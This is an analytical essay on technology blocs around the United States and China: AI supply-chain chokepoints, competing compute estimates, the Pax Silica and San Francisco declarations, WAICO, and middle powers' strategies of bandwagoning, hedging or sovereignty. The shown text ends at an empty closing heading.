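# Technology Blocs Around the Leading AI and Quantum Powers, and the Countries That Depend on Them

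## Who controls the technology that other countries need

A technology bloc is a group of states, often joined by companies, that shares critical technology within the group and restricts outsiders' access to it. Interest in such blocs has grown because advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs on equipment that only a few countries can make, and some of their governments now decide who may buy it. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026), but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it. Each has also started a group of states around its technology. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) was founded in Shanghai in July 2026 on China's initiative.

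The core is the few states that control inputs others cannot replace, and the periphery is the states that depend on those inputs. Peripheral states are not necessarily poor or weak. Middle powers such as France, India and the United Kingdom have real economic and administrative weight but do not develop AI at the frontier. A state is aligned when it adjusts its foreign, security or technology policy to fit the wishes of one great power. Removing a Chinese supplier from the national telephone network at Washington's request would be alignment, but buying American chips is not. Much of the disagreement about blocs is over how often buying a great power's technology leads to such policy changes.

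### The layers of the AI stack

Policy analysts use the term "AI stack" for the layers needed to run AI: minerals, energy, chipmaking machines, chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain more finely, into 14 layers and 137 elements, and separates the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where the work takes place. Companies with Swiss headquarters hold nine positions in this scheme, while production in Switzerland accounts for one. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four through activity on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of connection establishes government control by itself. A layer becomes a chokepoint when it has so few suppliers that one of them, or its government, can cut others off.

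China has the advantage at the bottom of the stack. It accounts for about 90 percent of the rare earths that semiconductor production requires, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). It also supplies more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use, and even that small share matters because a shortage of a single material can stop a factory. Other countries hold narrower positions. Japan makes roughly 90 percent of the world's photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to pattern circuits, according to *AI's Economic Winners*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Qatar produces helium, which chip factories also need, and Iran's efforts to block the Strait of Hormuz in early 2026 put that supply at risk.

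ASML, a Dutch company, is the only manufacturer of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce advanced chips. These machines use light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuits onto silicon.

Chip fabrication is almost as concentrated. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) accounted for 65 percent of the output of the world's foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, at the end of 2024 (Weymouth 2025, *Digital Disintegration*). That figure includes ordinary chips. TSMC makes the vast majority of the most advanced ones, according to CFR. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor to feed it data (Epoch AI, *AI chip components documentation*). South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron dominate that market.

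Nvidia, an American company that owns no chip factories, leads in chip design. Weymouth puts its share of data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip on which most AI runs, at 92 percent. *Relative AI Computational Power*, a February 2026 summary by the bank MUFG, puts its share of AI accelerators at over 80 percent. That is probably a wider category, which includes the custom chips of companies such as Google. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to *AI chips*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. The growth of Google's chips matters less to foreign governments than to Nvidia's shareholders, because Google and Broadcom are American too.

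Nvidia's market position depends on software as well as hardware. Developers program its chips through CUDA, a proprietary interface that has become the de facto industry standard. A competitor therefore has to offer a good chip and persuade customers to move years of existing code. Chinese chipmakers are at a particular disadvantage. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs.

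Most of these chips end up with a few very large buyers. Compute is the specialised processing capacity that trains and runs AI models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All but Meta rent out much of theirs through cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading model developers, own very little of the compute they use. China's facilities are smaller. It had three of the world's 60 or so largest AI data centres in mid-2026, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), and Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China does have plenty of electricity, generating twice as much as the United States. It also has a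 wide commercial reach, and Weymouth cites a count of 97 Chinese cloud zones in 37 partner countries.

Frontier models are the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. The United States produced 40 notable models in 2024, China 15 and Europe three, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. By August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all the compute used to train the frontier models in one large database, according to a chart by Poleg. Use is even more lopsided by one measure, with American models drawing 93 percent of visits to chatbot sites in August 2025, according to research cited by CFR. Website traffic misses some use of Chinese models, however, because Chinese developers often release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines without visiting the developer's site.

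### Why the counts of compute disagree

National shares of compute have become the usual rough measure of AI power because every model needs compute. The published shares do not agree. Epoch AI has counted large computing clusters by the country they are in, and has separately counted the chips each country has acquired. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, divides compute by the nationality of the companies that control it. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) repeats a figure from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry.

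| What the count covers | Source | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI clusters in the country, May 2025 | Epoch AI | about 75% | 15% |
| Compute under the control of the country's firms, January 2026 | *The Myth of the AI Race* | about 70% | about 10% |
| Compute that ended up in the country, 2022 to 2026 | Epoch AI | 72% | about 10% |
| "Intelligent computing capacity", by CAICT's method | Qian and Liu | 31% | 39% |

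The common claim that the two countries hold 90 percent between them comes from adding up the cluster figures, which depend on what outsiders can find. Federal Reserve staff (2026) note that the Chinese entries cover only verified systems, and treat those entries as lower bounds.

Counting by company gives different results because American firms build data centres abroad, and a site that Microsoft owns in Europe counts as American. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database assigns chips to the cloud company that owns them, not the laboratory that rents them. It also leaves out chips smuggled into China despite export controls, the rules that require a government licence before a company sends a technology abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), which would be about a third of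 all Chinese compute. If so, China's share rises from a tenth to about 14 or 15 percent, close to the cluster figure.

To count acquisitions, Epoch used customs records to follow shipments from Taiwan, where factories package nearly all advanced AI chips, and then added the chips that China makes for itself. The American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). In the same data, China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

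CAICT puts China ahead by using a broader count. Its *White Paper on China’s Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) gives China 33 percent of the world's total compute, counting 19.6 million general-purpose servers alongside 500,000 AI servers. Most of these machines are of little use for training a frontier model. The "intelligent" category is meant to be narrower, but in an earlier edition it gave China a surprising 52 percent and the United States 19 percent, as The Hindu reported, while the United States still ranked first overall.

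Chinese officials do not all share CAICT's ranking. The head of the National Data Administration placed China second in the world in August 2025, with 780 exaflops of intelligent computing (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second), according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). The industry ministry's figure for the end of 2024 was 90 exaflops (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2025). Construction does not explain a nearly ninefold rise in eight months. The two offices presumably measured at different levels of numerical precision, so their figures can't be compared directly. Counts that weight chips by performance are a better guide to who can supply other countries with advanced AI. Those counts put the United States at 70 to 78 percent and China at 10 to 15 percent.

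### What the leading powers cannot make

The United States leads in compute and designs the best AI chips, but it depends on Taiwan to make them, on a Dutch company for the chipmaking machines and on South Korea for much of the memory. It has tried to bring production home. TSMC has committed $165 billion to as many as six factories in Arizona, but CFR still expects the United States to have only about 28 percent of leading-edge chip manufacturing by 2032. The new factories will also still need foreign suppliers because, as Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US* observes, they draw on the same global supply chain. Nvidia also relies on minerals that China controls. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the United States cannot match China's industrial scale alone and needs a coalition to do it.

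China's dependence is more severe. The United States and its allies restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, and IFP, a think tank that favours strict controls, argues that these restrictions prevent Huawei and other Chinese companies from producing AI chips at scale. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Epoch also traced chips through the wider economy and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in semiconductor supply.

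A country can therefore belong to the core at one layer of technology and to the periphery at another. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are in the core at the layers they hold, but in the periphery at the layers above, where they use American clouds and models. Even a country that owns a chokepoint may not be entirely free to decide how to use it. The US government, for example, coordinated its chip controls with the Dutch and Japanese governments.

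### Quantum technology

Quantum technology may develop a similar structure, though it is at an earlier stage. It uses the behaviour of matter and light at very small scales, and it has three main branches. Quantum computers use qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. They could be far faster than ordinary computers at certain problems, such as simulating molecules or breaking some common forms of encryption. Quantum sensors measure time, gravity and magnetic fields very precisely, which helps submarines and aircraft navigate without satellites. Quantum communication sends encryption keys on single particles of light, so eavesdropping can be detected. American companies such as IBM and Google have led in computing, while China has built the most extensive communication network, including a satellite. Britain, Canada, Germany, France, Japan and Australia all have strong research and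 some significant companies. CFR puts Chinese government spending on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology together at $900 billion over a decade. Several designs of quantum computer are still competing, so it is hard to predict where the chokepoints will be.

### Techno-blocs and the power of firms

So far, the holders of these layers have mostly been companies. Stephen Weymouth, a political economist at Georgetown University, argues in the journal International Organization that blocs are primarily a reaction by governments to the power of these firms, which he calls "digital warlords". Nvidia, TSMC and ASML in chipmaking, the large cloud providers, and model developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek decide who gets access to advanced AI and on what terms. Their influence comes from owning the technical foundations, rather than from lobbying and employment as it does for ordinary multinationals.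 Weymouth cites CUDA as an example of a private rule with worldwide effect.

States cannot easily counter this power with existing tools. Trade agreements are designed to discipline governments rather than companies, and their categories, such as the distinction between goods and services, fit AI badly. Tax rules are based on physical production, which digital firms can avoid. Weymouth argues that governments therefore fall back on "strategic digital sovereignty", meaning authority over core digital infrastructure that a state exercises alone or through selective alliances. Acting alone, a state can ban a platform or control exports. But it cannot by itself secure the chips, energy, talent and capital located in other countries, so it forms a techno-bloc, a coalition that coordinates control over key inputs and excludes outsiders. Unlike an ordinary alliance, a techno-bloc includes firms,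 which governments either constrain or co-opt. In return, the firms gain markets, resources and predictable rules.

The United States and China practise what Weymouth calls AI mercantilism, building up capacity at home while denying inputs to rivals. The European Union has few dominant firms and uses access to its market to spread its regulations. Smaller states trade what they have. For example, in 2025 the United Arab Emirates offered finance and cheap energy, and agreed to adopt American technology security standards, in exchange for leading Nvidia chips.

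The warlord comparison probably overstates how free the firms are. Nvidia needed President Trump's permission, announced in December 2025, to sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. When Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which Segal reads as an apparent attempt to punish it. Segal considers the balance of power between American firms and their government unsettled, but has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China. A cloud provider may well have something like a warlord's power over a small state that negotiates with it, but the provider's own government has more means of controlling it.

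Weymouth also claims that blocs need not be exclusive, since a state might join one for compute and another for energy or regulation. He cites France, which belongs to the EU's regulatory bloc and finances data centres jointly with an Emirati fund. Such overlap is possible, but his examples involve partners who are not enemies. None involves a country that gets its most advanced chips from an American-led bloc while belonging to a Chinese-led one for the same purpose, and he himself describes the emerging order as one of "competing blocs". Whether a country could belong to both depends largely on the conditions that suppliers attach. The Emirati agreement already includes a condition on security standards, so it involves some alignment as well as trade, but it does not show that the Emirates would follow Washington on matters unrelated to chips.

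## The two groupings as they stand

The Emirati agreement is a bargain between two governments, while Pax Silica and WAICO are attempts to form broader groupings. Pax Silica is a set of political declarations that governments sign alongside the United States, whereas WAICO is an international organisation that countries join by treaty.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is meant to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and energy to semiconductors and data centres. Seven countries signed the founding Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the American think tank ITIF. By November there were about 27.

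Japan and South Korea, which lead in photoresists and memory, were founding signatories, but the Netherlands and Taiwan, home to two of the most important chokepoints, ASML and TSMC, were not. The European Union signed in June 2026 and committed to working with partners on AI and supply chain security. In the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), officials described the signature as a contribution to Europe's own "tech sovereignty". Shortly before, the Commission had adopted a package of measures for that purpose, including a second Chips Act. The EU evidently sees no contradiction between joining an American-led initiative and trying to strengthen its own industry. ASML still needs licences from the Dutch government for its most advanced exports.

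The United States also has a separate, looser text, the AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 countries had signed by August 2026. It covers access to AI, its development and use, and the digital infrastructure it needs, so it suits countries that want to use AI but make few of the parts. Countries that signed only this statement should not be counted as part of Pax Silica, because they have made no commitment on supply chain security.

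### The San Francisco Declaration

The newest text calls for more and has fewer signatories. On 15 November 2026, the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a retreat convened by Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on a State Department press release, and Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) list the same ten signatories.

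All seven founders signed, as did India, Qatar and the Emirates, but the EU did not. Press reports cited in Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026) suggest that the European Commission and the Dutch, German and Swedish governments will join "the initiative" later. The Commission had already signed the founding declaration when those reports appeared, so they probably concern the new declaration.

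The San Francisco Declaration is non-binding and, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The ten governments agreed on a common way to identify what they want to protect, which they call the foundations of "Super Intelligence" supply chains. In practice, these are much the same minerals, factories, energy and networks as the AI stack.

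One category covers sensitive technologies, including goods, software, materials and know-how. A technology belongs here if it could give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. The other covers critical infrastructure, such as ports, transport, energy networks and communications systems, where disruption, hostile control or leaked data could do serious harm.

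These definitions are broad enough to cover almost any advanced factory or large port. Their effect will depend on whether the ten governments turn them into a shared list of goods and sites, and then write that list into their own laws. This has happened with another non-binding text, the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some 40 countries coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Most of its members copy its control lists into national regulations.

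The part on infrastructure could also affect Chinese businesses already operating in signatory countries. Israel, for example, has a container terminal at Haifa that a Shanghai company has managed since it opened in 2021. The declaration does not name China, as Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out, and it does not oblige Israel to do anything about the terminal. Removing the operator at Washington's request would be a clear case of alignment.

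The signatories proposed five working groups to put their aims into practice. Two would cover innovation policy and the adoption of advanced AI in major industries, neither of which requires keeping technology from anyone. The other three, on supply chain cooperation, on "safe harbours" and supply chain security hubs, and on security and resilience, would probably do the more restrictive work. Officials would use all five groups to coordinate policy, but each government would keep the power to license exports, block investments or exclude suppliers. The declaration calls on governments to enforce their existing policies more strongly.

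*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle" and accuses them of "blockading the AI supply chain". The charge of exclusivity has some basis, since only ten of Pax Silica's participants signed. The blockade charge fits the declaration much less well than it fits American export controls, which are older than Pax Silica and apply whether or not anyone signs.

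### The money and projects behind Pax Silica

In March 2026 the US State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for critical minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. It hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would contribute too. Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that follows federal records, could not establish that Congress had appropriated any of the money or that the department had spent any.

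Even the full amount would be less than one six-hundredth of the $165 billion TSMC has committed to Arizona. The fund might help open a mine or a refinery, but it could do little to reduce China's 90 percent share of rare earths unless private investors contributed many times more.

The most detailed project is a cargo system called the Silicon Highway, which would begin in Panama. It would verify shipments cryptographically and use AI to check manifests, customs declarations and shipping records for discrepancies. Qualifying cargo would pass through customs faster, while inspectors concentrated on riskier shipments. The State Department proposed up to $50 million for the pilot and a possible expansion to other countries. It announced the competition on 12 August 2026 and closed applications eight days later. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not verify that anyone had won an award,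 and it reported that the public listing put the programme's estimated total funding at $0.

If the system works, approved shippers will have an advantage over other companies. This is closer to how a technology bloc operates than most of the declarations' contents, even though each country's customs authority would still decide under its own law. The system also raises the questions of who would see the shipping data and how a company could appeal if it were wrongly marked as a risk.

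A Pax Silica industrial hub planned for the Philippines has also met local resistance. Tens of thousands of people protested against the hub, which would be the size of 3,000 football fields, according to Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026). Finding land for a large industrial site is harder than signing a declaration, which a government can do without losing much political support.

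### WAICO

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. RCC, a body of mostly post-Soviet communications ministries, dates the proposal to 26 July 2025 in its announcement *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). For a year no country formally announced that it would join, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Then, on 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai.

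The founders included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia. Eight more countries signed two weeks later. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Dominica on 30 July and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July. This brought the total to 37. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 members, according to 曹 and 孙's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026), which does not name the extra member.

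WAICO's first 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, according to a Chinese estimate repeated in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. China accounts for a large part of that population, and SESEC observes that most members have limited technological capabilities. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which hold the chokepoints in chipmaking, are not members. WAICO therefore brings one major supplier of advanced AI together with many countries that need it, while Pax Silica includes several countries that supply one another.

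The founding agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026). A Council makes the decisions and can set up working groups, and a Secretariat carries the decisions out. Any state may join, and the Council can admit states and international organisations as observers.

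Signing a treaty of this kind usually shows an intention to join, and ratification makes the commitment legally binding. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). No other country had ratified by then, so the "founding members" in the foreign ministry's count are countries that have signed.

WAICO's main task is to build members' capacity to use AI, through training, joint research and exchanges between policymakers. It is also meant to match countries that need AI systems with those that can provide them, and to support the United Nations' work on AI and development. RCC adds harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source software.

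WAICO could probably do most to tie its members to China through standards. If members' governments bought only systems that met a WAICO standard, and Chinese companies already built to it, Chinese suppliers would have an advantage even without a rule against American ones. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will bring real pluralism or the de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards.

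Control of WAICO depends largely on arrangements that its members have not settled. SESEC describes the leadership and governance as unfinished, and in November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was still speaking of bringing the organisation into operation. China will effectively control WAICO if it pays most of the costs and fills the senior posts, but the organisation could develop differently if Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa can combine to outvote China on standards or spending.

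### How the two compare

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Non-binding declarations | A treaty, which China was the first to ratify |
| Membership | About 27 signatories of the founding declaration; ten of the San Francisco Declaration | 38 signatories, open to any state |
| Benefits offered | Supply chain projects, possible funding, faster customs | Training, joint research, matching with suppliers, open-source software |
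| Duties imposed | A political commitment to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure | Duties of membership after ratification; none reported that restricts technology |

WAICO has the stronger legal form, but it seems to ask for less change in its members' policies. A country can take WAICO's training courses and keep buying American chips. The San Francisco signatories have no treaty, yet they have agreed in principle to police technology transfers, review who controls their ports and reduce "excessive dependencies". A government that acted on all of this would have to substantially change its policy towards China.

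An American president can issue a declaration without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs, and a later president can abandon it just as easily. An organisation with a headquarters and staff is harder to close, but it can survive for decades while doing very little, so WAICO's legal status is weak evidence of its future influence.

WAICO's published aims cover sharing technology among members but not keeping it from outsiders, which is only half of what a technology bloc does. Pax Silica is meant to do both, but the restrictions still depend on each participating country's laws. The United States and China also impose their strongest measures, controls on exports of chips and rare earths respectively, under national law and without a vote in either grouping.

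Members have no guarantee of supply, either. The San Francisco signatories stressed the importance of "mutually beneficial access" to emerging technologies, but the reported terms do not exempt anyone from American export controls, so a signatory could still need an American licence for chips. Some countries have signed up on both sides, and Washington has warned them about this. However, none of the ten San Francisco signatories is on SESEC's list of WAICO members.

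### Whether either is a security bloc

Neither grouping contains a defence guarantee. The San Francisco Declaration comes closest in tone, stating that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". This resembles the language of a military alliance, but it doesn't commit participants to fight for one another. Times of Oman mentions no obligation for signatories to help one that is attacked, or even to compensate one whose supplies China cuts off.

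Some members have defence treaties with one another, but these are separate from the technology groupings. Of the nine countries that signed with the United States in San Francisco, Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom are American treaty allies. India, Israel, Singapore and the Emirates are not, and Qatar has only a security assurance in a 2025 presidential order. On the other side, China's only mutual defence treaty is with North Korea, which is not among the 37 WAICO members that SESEC lists. Russia has a defence pact with Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, all of which have joined WAICO, but China is not part of that pact.

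AUKUS comes closer to a security bloc built around technology. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States formed it in 2021, and it is best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Its second part, Pillar II, covers other military technologies, including AI and quantum technology. The three countries have tested AI-equipped drones together and worked on using common AI software to process sonar data on their maritime patrol aircraft. Their quantum work has concentrated on navigation and timing.

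In 2024 the United States exempted much of its defence trade with Australia and the United Kingdom from licensing, although it kept a list of excluded technologies. Pax Silica has yet to offer a concrete benefit of this kind, but only the three AUKUS countries enjoy it. They had been close allies for decades before AUKUS, so the exemption is better evidence that countries share sensitive technology with trusted allies than that sharing it creates alliances. AUKUS has no defence guarantee of its own, and its members rely on older treaties for that.

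NATO has both a defence guarantee and a technology programme. Its 32 members share strategies for AI and quantum technology and an accelerator for start-ups whose technology has military uses. But no country has to use a particular AI supplier to receive NATO's protection, and most members of Pax Silica and WAICO cannot join NATO. A true AI security bloc would make protection depend on technology policy, which neither Pax Silica nor WAICO does yet.

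The great powers also deal with each other directly. When WAICO's founders signed in July, Washington and Beijing were preparing for their first official talks on AI under President Trump, according to TNW. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen in November 2026, but any agreement on AI there is unconfirmed.

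## The case that most countries will have to attach themselves to one power

Some analysts expect that most countries will have to choose between the United States and China, although neither Pax Silica nor WAICO requires its members to do so. They reason that every country will need advanced AI, that only these two countries can supply it, and that they can therefore set political conditions.

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China, made an early version of this forecast in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. He expected the profits from AI to be concentrated in American and Chinese companies, while automation eliminated the cheap factory work that had helped poor countries industrialise. Their governments would then have to bargain with whichever power supplied their AI, offering markets and data in return for economic aid. Lee was thinking mainly of poor countries,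 but more recent writers extend the argument to rich ones. In *The New Bipolar World of AI*, Tugendhat defines sovereignty in AI as the ability to design, train, operate and secure one's own foundational systems. Britain, where he was security minister, would not meet that definition.

Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) make this case in the most detail in *The AI Divide*, an essay in Foreign Affairs. Both work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They are mostly concerned with middle powers, which they think could end up in "technological vassalage".

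### Access that a supplier can withdraw

Most countries get AI the way individuals do, through commercial products that foreign companies run. Each query goes to a data centre, where a frontier model answers it. If the company or its government cuts off access, the service stops at once. A government can't stockpile AI answers against an embargo as it can oil or artillery shells, because the model produces each answer only after it receives the query.

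Building data centres at home solves only part of this problem. Winter-Levy and Leicht note that a model running in a national data centre soon falls behind unless its developer keeps updating it, and that worn-out chips need replacing. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) makes a similar point about the "sovereign AI" that Washington now offers to help other countries build. The partner country decides how to configure the system and sets the rules for its use, but the underlying chips, models and cloud services remain American or under American control.

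Cutting a country off from frontier AI would do limited damage today, because few hospitals, power grids or armed forces need it to function. Winter-Levy and Leicht concede this, but expect the damage to grow as governments and companies build AI into essential services.

Customers may also matter less to AI companies than they did to earlier software companies. A software company can sell one more licence at almost no cost, so it wants every large market. Leicht argues in *Cut Off*, a May 2026 post, that frontier AI is different because each additional user takes up scarce chips. Developers are already short of compute, and a government that oversees access may want domestic firms served first. Falling prices don't solve the shortage, because they apply to last year's capabilities, while the newest models have become more expensive to run.

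Security concerns restrict access further. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, only to a small group of mainly American companies. ORF Middle East observes that institutions abroad could not compel a private American company to give them access, even where their regulators thought their financial systems needed it.

A country that does without frontier AI would still suffer from other people's use of it. Criminals can attack its banks with stolen or second-rate models, foreign competitors can automate, and hostile armies can buy better weapons. Its own defences would be weaker without the best tools. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* predicts a similar split worldwide, with benefits concentrated in well-placed countries and disruption falling hardest on the least prepared populations. This is probably the most persuasive step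 in the argument, because it rules out the simplest form of neutrality.

### How a lead might compound

Countries have caught up with technological leaders before, but Winter-Levy and Leicht think this will be harder with AI. Compute lets American and Chinese companies train better models, which attract more users and bring in revenue that pays for more compute. They see a milder precedent in the internet, where Europe's failure to capture the gains explains much of its decline relative to the United States.

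In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht described a second loop inside the laboratories, where developers use their best models to build the next ones and can prevent competitors from doing the same. He also expects a third loop in industry, where a company with better AI designs a better product, tests it sooner and feeds the results back into the model.

A short lead could matter much more if progress speeds up. Suppose that the best systems in two countries both double in capability every year, and that one country is six months ahead. Its systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the other country's. If both begin to double every month, the same six-month lead makes them 64 times as capable. Capability has no natural unit, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a country could stay six months behind while the gap in capability grows much larger.

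That result depends on very fast progress, and Leicht doesn't think a lead of a few months matters much yet outside cybersecurity. If a European company learns of a new material three months after an American one, and both need two years to build a production line, the delay is a minor problem. Not everyone expects the American lead to grow, either. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a workshop from the same month, describes the American window for shaping the spread of AI as narrow and probably shrinking.

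The revenue loop also has a weak point. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from the research group Forethought, notes that producers of general-purpose technologies often capture only a small part of the gains. Several AI companies selling similar products may push down one another's prices, and most of the factories, workers and other inputs that AI makes more productive are outside the United States. Much of the economic benefit could therefore arise in other countries.

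Leicht accepts that importing countries may become richer in absolute terms, but he worries more about relative power. If France depends on American AI for most of its economy and the United States depends on France for luxury goods, either could cut the other off, but France would suffer far more. Leicht argues that if the gap in power is large enough, a dominant power could demand land, military bases or natural resources and meet little effective resistance.

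### Three strategies and their weaknesses

Winter-Levy and Leicht see three realistic ways for a middle power to keep its access.

Bandwagoning means allying closely with one great power to secure access and protection. The United Kingdom, for example, has pursued regulatory cooperation and infrastructure deals with the United States. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) sees merit in this approach because the next big advance in cyber capability is unlikely to come from outside the United States or China. But the stronger power may lose interest or demand more in return. In December 2025, the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain over an unrelated issue, British food safety standards.

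A country that hedges keeps working ties with both powers so that neither can dictate terms. Malaysia, for example, courts data centre investment from both American and Chinese companies. Hedging requires few sacrifices and works well while markets stay open and the two powers' systems are compatible. But if either power starts to demand exclusivity, a hedging country could lose the access it has.

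The third strategy is sovereignty, which here means building enough capacity to develop frontier models at home. France claims to be doing this, but its plans fall short in energy, compute and talent. Leicht estimates that a serious attempt by a coalition of middle powers would cost about $500 billion over four years, and told 80,000 Hours that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion. The project would need about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which Washington could refuse to license. Its engineers would also want American coding agents, at least at first. A cheaper attempt might be worse than none. Leicht warns in *Import Imperatives* that governments with a struggling national champion tend to force their own offices and companies to use its inferior products.

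Most countries thus lack the resources for sovereignty whatever the great powers do, and they can hedge only as long as the great powers tolerate it. If that tolerance ends, bandwagoning is the only remaining strategy that gives them frontier AI. The forecast of two blocs depends largely on the great powers ceasing to tolerate hedging.

### When neutrality is possible

*In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, AI Frontiers, 2025) argued that neither Washington nor Beijing had decided what winning the AI race would mean, and that how much room other countries had to stay neutral depended on what the two governments decided.

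If both governments treat AI mainly as a weapon, they will keep the best models for a trusted circle, and middle powers will have to pick a patron. To join that circle, a country would have to be hard to replace and able to keep secrets. It would need hardened data centres, strict protection for model weights (the trained parameters) and well-enforced export controls. A country that adopted those policies at a patron's request would already be aligning its technology policy with the patron's. The San Francisco Declaration calls for some of the same policies.

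If both powers treat AI more like oil, they will want to sell it widely. A middle power then needs only a reliable income to buy from both sides. Leicht thought this might be the most stable and fairest outcome.

The United States could also restrict its models to protect its lead while China, unable to close the gap, gave its models away or sold them cheaply to win allies. Other countries would then have to choose between expensive access to the most advanced models and cheaper ones that might later prove inadequate.

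Events in 2026 look most like this mixed case. American developers limited access to their strongest cybersecurity models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 models with open weights in the same month as the Mythos announcement. The match is imperfect because Washington is also promoting AI exports. For now a country can use both suppliers, and it will have to choose only if it comes to need the capabilities that the United States withholds.

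Leicht argued that restrictions make more sense for the powers if AI's military value outweighs its commercial value, if the best models stay well ahead of those anyone can download, and if American-controlled chips remain scarce. In 2025 he found mixed evidence on the last two. He also noted that China was too far behind in chips and models to run a restrictive export regime of its own.

### The Vassal's Wager

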